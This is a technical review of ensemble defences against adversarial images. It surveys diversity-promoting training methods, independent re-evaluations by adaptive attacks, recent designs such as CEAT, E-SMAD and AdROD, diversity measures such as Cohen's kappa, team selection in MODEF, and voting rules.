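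The four verifiers with the highest accuracy on benign images, PNASNet, VGG and the two MobileNets, also have the four lowest scores under attack. The support vector machine, an older type of classifier that separates classes by the widest possible margin, has by far the highest score under attack, although it ranks ninth on benign images. The multilayer perceptron, a neural network without convolutional layers, comes second. Liu and colleagues likewise note that attacks transfer less well between different types of classifier.

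Chow and colleagues do not discuss this pattern. One possible explanation is that the target model is also an accurate convolutional network, so verifiers of the same kind rely on similar features. Another is that some of the accurate networks are fragile. PNASNet labelled only 15 per cent of all the FGSM images correctly, compared with 54 per cent for the target model, even though the attack was designed for the latter. Testing the verifiers on random noise as large as FGSM's perturbations would help to distinguish the two explanations. In either case, a strict accuracy filter favours the verifiers that did worst.

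It is unclear whether this holds for harder images. Chow and colleagues give transfer figures only for MNIST, and the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pools consist entirely of convolutional networks. On ImageNet the pattern is reversed. Inception v3, the most accurate verifier, correctly labelled 89 per cent of the images across twelve attacks on MobileNet, compared with 82 per cent for ResNet-50 and 79 per cent for each VGG network. These figures are higher than the networks' accuracy on benign images, presumably because the attacks started from images that MobileNet had labelled correctly, which tend to be easy.

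### Training models to fail differently

A defender who collects finished models has to accept whatever differences they have. The defender can instead train the models together and add a term to the training loss that penalises similarity. The main methods differ in which kind of similarity they penalise.

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, work on the predictions. They argue against rewarding models for making different errors, since modern networks make few errors on their training images and would have to give up accuracy to differ. Their method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), leaves the correct class alone and varies how each model spreads the rest of its probability. Training minimises the models' usual classification losses minus

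$$\mathrm{ADP} = \alpha\, H(\mathcal{F}) + \beta \log \det\bigl(\tilde{M}^{\top}\tilde{M}\bigr).$$

Each column of $\tilde{M}$ holds one model's probabilities for the wrong classes, rescaled to length 1. The determinant is 0 if two models spread their remaining probability identically and 1 if all the columns are perpendicular. Probabilities cannot be negative, so two columns are perpendicular only if no wrong class receives probability from both models. For a picture of a cat, one model might give its remaining probability to "dog" and another to "truck". Pang and colleagues expect that an attack that pushes the first model towards "dog" is then less likely to push the second there too.

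The other term, $H(\mathcal{F})$, is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is higher when the probability is more spread out. Pang and colleagues prove that the determinant has no effect without it. The determinant depends only on the proportions among the wrong classes' probabilities, so it could not stop each model from putting all its probability on the correct class. The entropy term keeps some probability on the wrong classes.

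ADP controls the models' predictions on the training images but not how those predictions change when someone alters an image. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, address this through the gradients that attackers use. If the loss gradients of two models point in similar directions, a change that raises one model's loss also raises the other's. They measure this with the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. For a whole ensemble the largest cosine between any two models is what matters, and they use a smooth approximation of it as the penalty, called the gradient alignment loss (GAL):

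$$\mathrm{GAL} = \log \sum_{a<b} \exp\Bigl(\cos\bigl(\nabla_x J_a, \nabla_x J_b\bigr)\Bigr),$$

where $J_a$ is the loss of model $a$. The penalty requires a small change to the networks. Standard ReLU units output zero for negative inputs, which fills the gradients with zeros and stalls training, so Kariyappa and Qureshi use a version that keeps a slight slope there.

The cosine can also measure the diversity of existing models. It relates more directly to attacks than kappa does, but computing it requires the models' gradients, whereas kappa requires only their labels.

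Two gradients can point in opposite directions, but among five, some pair always has a cosine of at least −1/4, so that is the lowest value all the pairs can share. *Defending Adversarial Examples by Negative Correlation Ensemble* (2022) criticises GAL for ignoring this optimum and for letting the gradients differ in size, which may make some models count for more than others. Perpendicular gradients do not stop an attacker who knows all the models. When five gradients are perpendicular and equally long, a step along their sum raises every model's loss at about 45 per cent of the rate of a step against one model alone. If the losses are roughly linear, the attacker therefore needs a perturbation a little over twice as large.

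Kariyappa and Qureshi test GAL only against transfer attacks. Their attacker knows the architecture and the training data, trains a surrogate ensemble of five models and attacks the surrogate. They tested ensembles of five ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 against a version of BIM with momentum. When the attack could change pixels by up to 0.03, about 8 brightness steps, accuracy rose from 10 per cent for an ordinary ensemble to 50 per cent with GAL. When it could change them by up to 0.09, accuracy rose only from 6 to 12 per cent. GAL also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 88.9 to 84.0 per cent.

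Ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial images made on other models to the training data, did better than GAL in the same test. It reached 66.5 per cent at 0.03, with a benign accuracy of 87.9 per cent. Combining the two methods raised the 66.5 per cent to 74 per cent, so adding GAL still helps.

*TRS* (2021) adds smoothness to the gradient penalty. For each pair of models it penalises both the alignment of their gradients and the size of the gradients in the neighbourhood of the image. A standard inequality shows why alignment alone is not enough. If the gradient of a second model's loss $J_2$ changes at a rate of at most $L$, then

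$$J_2(x+\delta) \le J_2(x) + \nabla J_2(x)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{L}{2}\|\delta\|^2 .$$

When an attacker moves along the first model's gradient and the second model's gradient is perpendicular to it, the middle term is zero. The last term can still be large enough to cause a misclassification if the loss is strongly curved. Similarly, under the upper bound on transfer in *TRS*, low alignment guarantees little transfer only if the models are also smooth.

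However, smoothness may have a drawback. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, found that limiting how fast networks' outputs can change makes each network more robust on its own but makes adversarial images transfer more readily between them, so the two effects partly cancel in an ensemble. The proposed remedy, LOTOS, makes corresponding layers of different networks most sensitive to different directions. This agrees with the bound in *TRS*, which requires both smoothness and misalignment.

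*DVERGE* (2020) targets the features that the models rely on. It builds on the idea that networks use "non-robust" features, patterns which do help to predict the label but which a tiny change to the image can reverse. To keep the models from sharing such features, *DVERGE* takes a picture $x_s$, such as a cat, and changes it slightly until a layer inside model $j$ responds as it would to some other picture $x$, such as a truck. Model $i$ must still answer "cat". *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) gives the training objective for model $i$ as

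$$\min_{h^i}\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{j\ne i} \ell\bigl(h^i(\tilde{x}_j),\, y_s\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $\tilde{x}_j$ is the altered picture, $y_s$ its correct label and $\ell$ the classification loss. The original formula also had a loss for unaltered images, but in practice *DVERGE* leaves it out. Every model thus learns to withstand images that mislead the others. The objective does not include images designed to mislead all of them at once.

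### What happened when others tested these ensembles

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks that circumvented thirteen published defences, including ADP. The papers proposing these defences had typically included adaptive attacks, but the attacks were incomplete. Tramèr and colleagues stress that no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen and that an attack has to be tuned by hand to each defence. An ensemble that withstands standard attacks may therefore still fail against one designed for it.

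These attacks had full access, whereas the penalties are meant to reduce transfer between models. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out that if ADP reduces transfer, attacks made without access to the ensemble should fail, and that Pang and colleagues had not tried an adaptive attack of that kind.

More recent papers have re-tested the older methods as baselines. *E-SMAD* (Naseem, Hu and colleagues, 2026) attacked ADP and GAL with full access to both. On CIFAR-10, BIM and PGD succeeded on every image against both defences, while the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on every image against ADP and 97 per cent against GAL. BIM and PGD could change each pixel by up to 0.1, or about 25 brightness steps, which is three times the usual limit. The test therefore shows that both defences fail under large perturbations but gives little evidence about small ones.

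In *Learning from Peers*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used the usual limit of 0.031 and also trained every ensemble on adversarial images. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ensembles of three ResNet-20 networks. The attacker had full access to all three networks.

| Training method | Benign | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 84.2 | 46.0 | 36.1 |
| GAL | 79.6 | 42.6 | 34.7 |
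| TRS | 80.4 | 45.7 | 39.1 |
| DVERGE | 85.4 | 48.7 | 44.3 |
| Adversarial training with no added penalty | 85.5 | 56.4 | – |
| Li and colleagues' method (CEAT) | 85.7 | 59.3 | 51.8 |

The row without a penalty comes from a separate experiment in which Li and colleagues removed the components of their method one by one. The plain ensemble in that row beats all four diversity methods against PGD. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the ADP, GAL and TRS models shared one optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights, while each model in the plain ensemble had its own. *DVERGE* also used separate optimisers, but trained its models against attacks on individual models rather than on the whole ensemble. Still, the result suggests that the optimiser setup and the choice of training attacks matter at least as much as the diversity penalty.

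### Three designs from 2025 and 2026

Li and colleagues' method, collaborative ensemble adversarial training (CEAT), does not try to make the models different. It starts from the observation that in a team of three, the third model's vote matters most when the other two disagree. While training model $a$, CEAT therefore gives extra weight to images on which models $b$ and $c$ differ. The weight is

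$$e^{\mu\,|h_b(\tilde{x})-h_c(\tilde{x})|},$$

where $h_b$ and $h_c$ are the probabilities that the two models assign to the correct class of the adversarial image $\tilde{x}$. It multiplies a penalty on the difference between model $a$'s outputs for the adversarial and the benign image. With $\mu = 5$, as in the table, an image on which $b$ and $c$ agree gets a weight of 1, and one on which they disagree completely gets about 148. A similar term for benign images protects ordinary accuracy.

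Against PGD, CEAT is about three points more accurate than plain adversarial training. Against AutoAttack, it reaches 51.8 per cent, so nearly half of the attacked images still get a wrong label. That is four points better than FASTEN, the best rival that Li and colleagues tested. They also report the best results against transfer attacks, though only in a chart. Using ResNets of three different depths instead of three identical ones raised the AutoAttack figure by only one point. None of the attacks was designed for CEAT, but its results are more credible than those of many ensembles because its training does not depend on hiding gradients.

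E-SMAD uses distillation, in which "student" networks learn from the output probabilities of a "teacher" network. A setting called the temperature controls how evenly those probabilities are spread. Naseem and colleagues train three students with the same architecture and give each its own set of temperatures. The correct class always gets the lowest temperature, and the other classes get the rest in a random order that differs between students. Each student therefore learns slightly different similarities between classes. The ensemble averages the students' raw class scores. The defender can train E-SMAD's students one at a time, unlike the models in ADP and GAL.

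The attacks on E-SMAD used full access and standard settings, with pixel changes of up to 0.1 for FGSM, BIM and PGD. These are the success rates on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for the version with the highest temperatures.

| Attack | Teacher alone | Average single student | Three students together |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 90.8 | 36.4 | 34.9 |
| BIM | 99.5 | 41.8 | 40.5 |
| PGD | 99.5 | 87.8 | 88.7 |
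| Carlini–Wagner | 99.5 | 100 | 100 |

A single student provides nearly all of the improvement over the teacher. Combining three students changes the success rates by about one point, so the different temperatures do not seem to produce models that fail differently.

The improvement is also doubtful. BIM and PGD ran with the same limit, step size and number of steps, so they should differ only in PGD's random start, yet PGD succeeded more than twice as often. This is a typical sign of gradient masking, where a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the model's errors. The loss is probably too flat around the original image to guide BIM, and a small random step is enough to escape the flat area. Chow and colleagues had already described distillation as a gradient-masking defence. Naseem and colleagues tried no transfer, query or adaptive attacks, and transfer attacks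 would not depend on the students' gradients.

*AdROD*, by Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), protects a self-driving car's camera against printed patches that stop an object detector from noticing, for instance, a stop sign. Its results do not carry over directly to image classifiers, because a detector has to find objects as well as label them. It is relevant here because it creates new verifiers for every frame. An attacker could in principle collect all ten of MODEF's public verifiers and attack them together, but an attacker facing *AdROD* cannot know which detectors will be running.

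A generator network turns random noise into small changes to the weights of a standard detector. Ten of the resulting detectors, each slightly different, examine each frame. During training, a penalty on correlated weights keeps the detectors different from one another. The same noise also determines how the system shuffles the pixels within each 4×4 block of the image, so each detector trains on images shuffled in its own way. Training uses only benign images.

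Wu and colleagues tested varied weights and shuffled pixels separately and together, using a patch designed for the undefended detector. The patch hid a stop sign 73 per cent of the time without a defence, 61 per cent with varied weights, 50 per cent with shuffled pixels and 20 per cent with both. Detectors that differed only in their weights therefore still often failed together. Combining the two defences also lowered a standard accuracy score on benign images from 0.56 to 0.42. A more careful method of merging the detections raised it to 0.54. This method treats strong disagreement among the detectors about a faint object as a sign that someone is trying to hide it.

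*AdROD* is also the only one of the three papers to test its design against attacks built specifically to defeat it. In the strictest test, the attacker knew everything except the random noise used at run time, and optimised the patch against detectors drawn from the real generator. The highest success rate was 26 per cent. The attack was less successful when the attacker also tried to reduce disagreement among the detectors so that the merging rule would miss the object.

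These attacks might have done more damage if they had been better tuned. When Wu and colleagues optimised a patch against ten generated detectors instead of two, its success against the undefended detector fell from 62 to 22 per cent, even though that detector was part of the target. This suggests that the optimisation was working poorly. Outdoors, with a printed patch on a real stop sign, the attack succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time against *AdROD*. In a separate test with another camera and a moving vehicle, it succeeded 31 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent against the undefended detector.

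Running ten detectors on a small onboard computer reduced the speed from 67 to 5.4 frames per second. Wu and colleagues therefore also built a version that normally runs only the standard detector and starts the others when a tracked object suddenly disappears. It processes about 69 frames per second without an attack and 14 during one. In the outdoor test, the patch succeeded slightly more often against this version (5.8 per cent of the time) because the system reacts only after losing the sign for a few frames.

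## Measuring diversity and choosing a team

Verifiers can outvote a misled classifier only if they don't make the same mistake. A defender therefore wants to know how often the models in the pool fail together, and to pick a team whose members rarely do.

### Why independent errors help

If five classifiers each label 70 per cent of images correctly and make their errors independently, a majority vote among them is correct 83.7 per cent of the time. Chow and colleagues use this example to explain why a team can beat its members. For an odd number $n$ of classifiers with accuracy $a$, the chance that most of them are right is

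$$P = \sum_{i=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, a^i (1-a)^{n-i}.$$

For five classifiers, $P$ is the sum of the chances that exactly three are right (30.9 per cent), exactly four (36.0) and all five (16.8). With 101 classifiers, $P$ exceeds 99.9 per cent.

By the same formula, voting lowers accuracy when the members are wrong more often than right. Five independent classifiers that are each 30 per cent accurate reach only 16.3 per cent by majority vote. Attacks can make members this unreliable. On the digits that Chow and colleagues altered with BIM, nine of MODEF's ten verifiers were right less than half the time. A team can still succeed if the wrong votes scatter over several labels, but the formula no longer guarantees it.

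Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, prove two results about such votes. (A Rashomon set is a group of models that perform almost equally well on the same task.) Suppose an attack misleads each of $k$ models with probability at most $p$, where $p$ is below one half. If the models fail independently, the probability that the majority is wrong is at most

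$$\bigl(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\bigr)^{k}.$$

With $p = 0.3$, the bound is 65 per cent for five models and 0.015 per cent for 101. It is loose for small teams, since the true figure for five is 16.3 per cent, but it shrinks exponentially as the team grows.

The other theorem allows the failures of any two models to have a correlation of up to $\rho$. The bound becomes

$$\frac{v}{v + \left(\tfrac12-p\right)^2}, \qquad v = p(1-p)\Bigl(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\Bigr),$$

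where $v$ is the largest possible variance of the share of models that the attack misleads. Adding models lowers $v$, but never below $\rho\,p(1-p)$. With $p = 0.3$ and a modest correlation of 0.2, the bound is 65 per cent for five models and 52 per cent for 101, and it never falls below 51 per cent however many models join. This is an upper limit, so the true failure rate may be much lower. It need not approach zero, though. If one attacked image in ten misleads every model in the pool, any team from that pool will fail at least 10 per cent of the time.

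MODEF's results on unaltered digits show that real classifiers are far from independent. One of its teams has five members with accuracies between 98.6 and 99.5 per cent. If their errors were independent, most of the members would be wrong together on about seven images in a million, so probably on none of the 10,000 test images. The team mislabelled 49 of them, compared with 54 for its best member alone.

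### Measuring how two models fail

Suppose a defender tests two models, A and B, on 1,000 images and gets these counts:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 900 | 40 |
| A wrong | 30 | 30 |

A is 94 per cent accurate and B is 93 per cent accurate. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.06 × 0.07 of the images, or about 4 in 1,000. They are both wrong on 30 in 1,000, about seven times as many.

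Cohen's kappa compares the agreement between two models with the agreement to expect by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

In the version of kappa that looks only at right and wrong answers, two models agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. A and B agree on 93 per cent of the images, so $p_o = 0.93$. Chance agreement is $p_e = 0.94 \times 0.93 + 0.06 \times 0.07 = 0.878$, and kappa is 0.42. A value of 1 means the models always agree, and negative values mean they agree less than chance would predict. As *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out, kappa is 0 exactly when the errors are independent given the two accuracies. Plain agreement has no fixed value for independent errors, because it mostly reflects accuracy. Two models that are each 99 per cent accurate agree on at least 98 per cent of images, however much their errors overlap. *LAION-C* (2025) found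 kappas between 0.15 and 0.45 when it compared the errors of vision models with those of people.

Liu and colleagues, and Wei and Liu, list several alternatives to kappa. In the table below, $a$ is the number of images models A and B both get right, $b$ the number only A gets right, $c$ the number only B gets right, $d$ the number both get wrong, and $n$ the total.

| Measure | Formula | Value for A and B | If errors were independent | More diverse if |
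|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa | $(p_o-p_e)/(1-p_e)$ | 0.42 | 0 | lower |
| Q statistic | $(ad-bc)/(ad+bc)$ | 0.91 | 0 | lower |
| Correlation | $(ad-bc)/\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}$ | 0.43 | 0 | lower |
| Disagreement | $(b+c)/n$ | 0.07 | 0.12 | higher |
| Double fault | $d/n$ | 0.03 | 0.004 | lower |

Kappa, Q and the correlation all have the same sign as $ad - bc$, so they always agree on whether two models fail together more often than chance predicts, but their scales differ. Q is close to 1 for A and B even though B correctly classifies half of the images that A gets wrong. Q is 1 whenever $b$ or $c$ is zero, however large the other is, so it distinguishes poorly between pairs of accurate models. Disagreement tends to rise as models become less accurate. Double fault is the easiest measure to relate to a defence, because if A is the target model and B its only verifier, the 30 images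 that both get wrong cannot be corrected.

The entropy measure covers a whole team. If $r_j$ of the $M$ members label image $j$ correctly, it is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\min(r_j,\; M-r_j)}{M-\lceil M/2\rceil}.$$

An image adds nothing to $S$ if all members are right or all are wrong, and adds the most if the team splits as evenly as possible. For three members, $S$ is the share of images that some members get right and others get wrong. An image that two members get right counts the same as one that only one member gets right, although a majority vote succeeds on the first and fails on the second. A high $S$ can therefore come from images on which the vote fails.

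Liu and colleagues observed that most of these measures correlate with one another, so replacing kappa with another would probably change the choice of team less than changing the test images would. Any such score also has a margin of error, which *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) examines. By a standard approximation, the kappa of 0.42 for A and B has a margin of about ±0.13 with 1,000 images and ±0.04 with 10,000.

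### What the published kappas measure

Cohen designed kappa to compare labels rather than right and wrong answers. In that version, with $K$ classes,

$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{N_{ii}}{N} - \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{N_{i*}}{N}\cdot\frac{N_{*i}}{N}}{1 - \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{N_{i*}}{N}\cdot\frac{N_{*i}}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of images, $N_{ii}$ counts those that both models put in class $i$, $N_{i*}$ those that one model puts there, and $N_{*i}$ those that the other does. The two versions can give very different numbers. If the 1,000 images above came from ten equally common classes, chance agreement on labels would be about 10 per cent, and the kappa for A and B would be around 0.9 instead of 0.42.

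The MODEF and XEnsemble papers both give the label version, but with a minus sign between $N_{i*}/N$ and $N_{*i}/N$, which should be multiplied. This is presumably a misprint. Each model's label shares add up to 1, so with the minus sign the chance term would always be zero, and kappa would be the share of images on which the models agree.

It is harder to tell which images Chow and colleagues counted. They define $N$ as the number of test images on which the two models give inconsistent predictions. Two models never agree on such images, so kappa could not be positive, yet the values they report for MNIST run from 0.25 to 0.86. Using the full test set doesn't reproduce their values either. They report 0.36 for the multilayer perceptron, which mislabels 239 of the 10,000 test digits, and PNASNet, which mislabels 50. Even if the perceptron also mislabelled all 50 of the digits that PNASNet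 did, only one model would be right on the other 189, and the right-or-wrong kappa could be at most 0.34. The label version would be above 0.96.

Wei and Liu probably counted the images that at least one model in the pool mislabels. They write that their kappa uses "negative examples", and *Promoting High Diversity Ensemble Learning with EnsembleBench* (2020), from the same group, describes pooling all the models' errors as the typical way to collect these examples.

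This choice of images has a large effect. The right-or-wrong kappa for A and B falls from 0.42 to −0.52 when it is computed only on the 100 images that at least one of them gets wrong. It rises back to 0.31 if the calculation also includes 200 images that A and B both get right but other models in the pool mislabel. A pair's score therefore depends on which other models are in the defender's pool.

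It also makes inaccurate models look more diverse, because the accurate ones get most of the pooled images right. On MNIST, MODEF's four least accurate verifiers have the lowest average kappa with the other nine, and their kappa rises with accuracy: the multilayer perceptron (0.38), the support vector machine (0.56), CNN-4 (0.58) and LeNet (0.59). The six most accurate all lie between 0.68 and 0.71. Choosing low-kappa teams from this pool therefore mostly means choosing the less accurate verifiers, which on the whole withstood the attacks better.

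### From pairs to teams

MODEF first computes kappa for every pair of models, which gives 45 values for ten verifiers. It then averages the pairwise kappas within each of the 968 possible teams of three or more, and discards teams whose average is above a threshold, which Chow and colleagues do not give. When an image arrives, the system draws one of the remaining teams at random or uses one that the defender picked from them beforehand. XEnsemble works in much the same way, except that the target model belongs to every team and counts towards its average.

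The same procedure can be used to choose denoisers, with kappa measuring agreement between the labels that the target model gives to two cleaned copies of an image. MODEF has only two denoisers for each dataset, so there was no team to choose. Its standard verifier team on CIFAR-10 consists of all ten verifiers, so kappa excluded no verifiers there either. The experiments on choosing verifiers cover only MNIST for MODEF, and CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for related systems.

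Ranking by average kappa favours small teams. The average for a team of five equals the mean of the averages of its ten trios, so at least one trio scores no higher than the full team. A single list of all teams therefore always has a team of the minimum size in first place or tied for it, even when a larger team would vote better. To avoid this, Wei and Liu describe keeping a separate list for each team size and taking the lowest-kappa team from each.

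Testing every possible team is practical with ten models but not with much larger pools, since twenty models form more than a million teams. Liu and colleagues suggest starting from a larger team and removing members. A member's score rises with each correct label, rises more if the rest of the team is wrong, and falls when the member repeats the team's errors. The defender can also remove each member in turn and check directly whether the team's accuracy rises.

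### Did low-kappa teams do better?

Chow and colleagues compared three verifier teams on MNIST. They drew one at random from all possible teams ("random") and another at random from the list of low-kappa teams ("random kappa"). The third was the team on that list with the highest prediction accuracy ("best kappa"). The table gives each team's average kappa, calculated from the pairwise values they report. The last two columns give the percentage of attacked images labelled correctly, averaged over ten attacks.

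| Team | Verifiers | Average kappa | Benign accuracy, % | Average member under attack | Team under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | CNN-5, CNN-4, LeNet, MobileNet-v2, VGG | 0.68 | 99.5 | 57 | 70 |
| Random kappa | CNN-6, LeNet, VGG | 0.70 | 99.2 | 61 | 76 |
| Best kappa | Multilayer perceptron, MobileNet, support vector machine | 0.45 | 98.9 | 70 | 89 |

Chow and colleagues conclude that low-kappa teams often do better than random ones because their members fail more independently. The random kappa team does not support this explanation. Its average kappa is slightly higher than the random team's, and higher than the 0.63 average over all pairs in the pool. A threshold loose enough to admit it would also have admitted the random team. Lower kappa therefore does not explain the rise in the score from 70 to 76 per cent.

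The best kappa team is more diverse by this measure and does much better, but most of its success comes from one member, the support vector machine. Alone, it labels 88 per cent of the attacked images correctly, one point less than the team. The team does better than the support vector machine on six of the ten attacks and worse on the other four, which are all versions of CW∞ and CW₂. The three teams also rank in the same order as their members' average performance. Adding MODEF's denoisers narrows the gap between the teams, to 87, 89 and 94 per cent including rejected images, so the choice of verifiers matters less in the full system.

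It is also unclear how the best kappa team was chosen. The team of CNN-4, LeNet and the multilayer perceptron has a lower average kappa, at 0.38. "Highest prediction accuracy" cannot mean accuracy on benign images, because the best kappa team is the least accurate of the three on those. If Chow and colleagues meant accuracy on the attacked images, they picked the team using the test results, and 89 per cent is an optimistic estimate of what a defender who had to choose a team beforehand could achieve.

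The sister papers made similar comparisons, in which "best kappa" does mean the lowest average kappa among teams of the same size. The averages below come from Wei and Liu and include the target model. The success rates are Wei and Liu's defence success rates for CIFAR-10 and Liu and colleagues' accuracies under attack for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Team | Verifiers | Average kappa | Success under attack, % |
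|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random | ResNet-20, -44, -110 | 0.435 | 79.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random kappa | All five ResNets | 0.453 | 83.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Best kappa | ResNet-20, -44, -56 | 0.430 | 87.1 |
| ImageNet | Random | VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-50 | 0.332 | 92.8 |
| ImageNet | Random kappa | All four verifiers | 0.332 | 89.3 |
| ImageNet | Best kappa | VGG-16, ResNet-50, Inception v3 | 0.322 | 95.1 |

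The team with the lowest kappa performs best on both datasets. On ImageNet it also beats its strongest member by about six points, which is better evidence that combining models helps than the MNIST result. But the differences in kappa are tiny. On CIFAR-10 the random and best-kappa teams differ by 0.005, well within the margin of error for a single pair, and the random team has the third-lowest kappa of the ten possible trios. These two teams differ in only one verifier. The best-kappa team has ResNet-56 instead of ResNet-110 and ResNet-56 is slightly weaker under attack, which makes that team's gain of more than seven points hard to explain.

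Part of the gap may not come from diversity. On benign CIFAR-10 images, the random team is 89.3 per cent accurate, although each of its members is at least 91.8 per cent accurate. A combined vote is rarely less accurate than the team's least accurate member, so the votes may have been handled differently between the runs.

On ImageNet the random team beat the random kappa team by 3.5 points, although the random kappa team has the same members plus Inception v3, the best single verifier. Liu and colleagues conclude that a high kappa can help to rule out bad teams, but a low one doesn't guarantee the best team.

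All three comparisons use one team of each kind. A single random team is weak evidence about random teams in general, and the tests used only about 100 original images per dataset. A better experiment would score all 968 teams and plot success against kappa, which takes little computation once each model's predictions for the attacked images are saved. None of the three papers reports such a plot.

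### From benign diversity to robustness

Researchers doubted the link between diversity and accuracy long before anyone used diversity to defend against adversarial images. In *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles and Their Relationship with the Ensemble Accuracy*, Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003) compared ten measures, including the Q statistic, correlation, disagreement, double fault and entropy. They found that the measures were strongly related to one another but only weakly related to the gain from combining classifiers, and they questioned whether the measures were useful for building real ensembles.

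Defences add a further difficulty, because kappa describes errors on benign images while the vote has to succeed on attacked ones. Hsu and colleagues give a simple inequality for the latter. If $f$ is a verifier and $g$ the attacked model, then

$$|\,\mathrm{error}(f) - \mathrm{error}(g)\,| \;\le\; \text{share of attacked images on which } f \text{ and } g \text{ disagree}.$$

If the target model mislabels every attacked image and a verifier disagrees with it on 30 per cent of them, the verifier can be right on at most 30 per cent. Disagreement under attack is therefore necessary for the verifier to be right, but not sufficient, because the verifier may choose another wrong label.

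A defender who doesn't know the attack can't measure that disagreement in advance. Hsu and colleagues therefore tested whether disagreement on unaltered data could stand in for it. For six tables of personal data, such as records for predicting loan defaults, they generated between 100,000 and 1.5 million small decision trees of nearly equal accuracy. They attacked the best tree and gave the altered records to the others. Trees that disagreed more with the attacked tree on unaltered data tended to withstand the attack better. The rank correlation was positive for all six tables and above 0.7 for four. This is the most direct support for choosing teams by their disagreement on unaltered data, though small decision trees are very different from image networks, and the attacker targeted only one tree.

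The same paper also explains how the stand-in can fail. A linear classifier draws a flat boundary between two classes. Shifting that boundary sideways without turning it changes the labels of some benign images, so the original and shifted classifiers disagree on them. But the same perturbation pushes images towards both boundaries equally fast, because the weights of the two classifiers point in the same direction. The pair therefore looks diverse when measured by kappa, which compares only labels, even though both classifiers share the same weakness. Measuring gradient similarity would reveal this.

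Focal diversity tries to improve the measure by counting only the images that one chosen model, the focal model, gets wrong. *EnsembleBench* found no clear correlation between diversity and ensemble accuracy when it sampled from the pooled errors of all models, and filtering teams by their average diversity did not help. The correlation improved when it treated each model in turn as the focal model and compared only teams that contained that model. In the example above, if A is the focal model, only the 60 images that A mislabels count, and B gets 30 of them right. If B is the focal model, 70 images count, and A gets 40 of them right.

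The paper likens the focal model to the target model in a defence. The idea suits verifiers, because they need to be right when the target is wrong. Yanzhao Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021) developed the method further in *Boosting Ensemble Accuracy by Revisiting Ensemble Diversity Metrics*, and the group later used it to prune large ensembles and choose teams of language models. This work mainly aims to improve accuracy on ordinary data. For a defence, adversarial images made on the target model would be a more relevant sample than the target's errors on benign images, but a team chosen using those adversarial images might work only against the attacks that produced them.

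### Do different architectures fail differently?

Defenders often hope to get diversity by combining different architectures, but recent evidence on whether this works is mixed. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared the errors of different deep networks after fitting an optimal linear classifier to each network's features. The average kappa between networks was 0.23, about the same as between monkeys when their neural responses were analysed the same way. The paper attributes the far higher values between networks in earlier work to biases in the classifiers' decisions. If so, some of the shared errors come from the last step, where a network turns its features into a label, and a defender could reduce them without changing the architecture.

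Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, used disagreement between two safety classifiers to catch attacks aimed at one of them, working with text rather than images. The study found no strong evidence that differences in architecture made this work ($p = 0.07$), but with only four models, it could easily have missed a real effect.

*Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) gives the clearest case of shared failure. It trained ten kinds of model to classify each pixel of a hyperspectral image, which records many wavelengths of light, and tested them on areas separate from the training areas. The gap in performance between the best and worst architectures was eleven times the typical variation between training runs. Yet two models' sets of misclassified pixels overlapped by 0.47 on average, and by 0.54 among the four strongest models,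 which came from four different families. Of the pixels that at least one model got wrong, 30 per cent were misclassified by seven or more.

The number of pixels fell as the count of models misclassifying them rose to six, but it rose again at nine and ten, where independent errors would have left very few. In one run, all ten models missed the same 1,779 pixels, and 83 per cent of their wrong answers there labelled class 8 as class 15. The reverse error was rare. No attacker caused these errors, but a vote among the ten models would still have returned the wrong label for most of those pixels, with too little disagreement to raise suspicion.

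## Combining the votes: repair, reject or accept

An ensemble defence needs a rule for turning its members' predictions into one label or a rejection. Different rules can give different results for the same predictions.

### Voting rules

A label wins a majority vote if more than half of the members choose it, and a plurality vote if it gets more votes than any other label. If five verifiers label a picture 4, 4, 9, 7 and 3, the plurality answer is 4, but there is no majority. Liu and colleagues count a missing majority as an error, while MODEF's denoising team rejects the image. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) also covers unanimity, where an attack succeeds only if every model chooses the same wrong label. However, a single mistaken model is then enough to reject a benign image.

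Confidence averaging uses the members' probabilities. With $n$ verifiers, the answer for an image $x$ is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_j \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} V_{i,j}(x),$$

where $V_{i,j}(x)$ is the probability that verifier $i$ assigns to class $j$. MODEF's verifiers use this rule. Some class always has the highest average, so the rule never rejects an image unless the defender adds a threshold.

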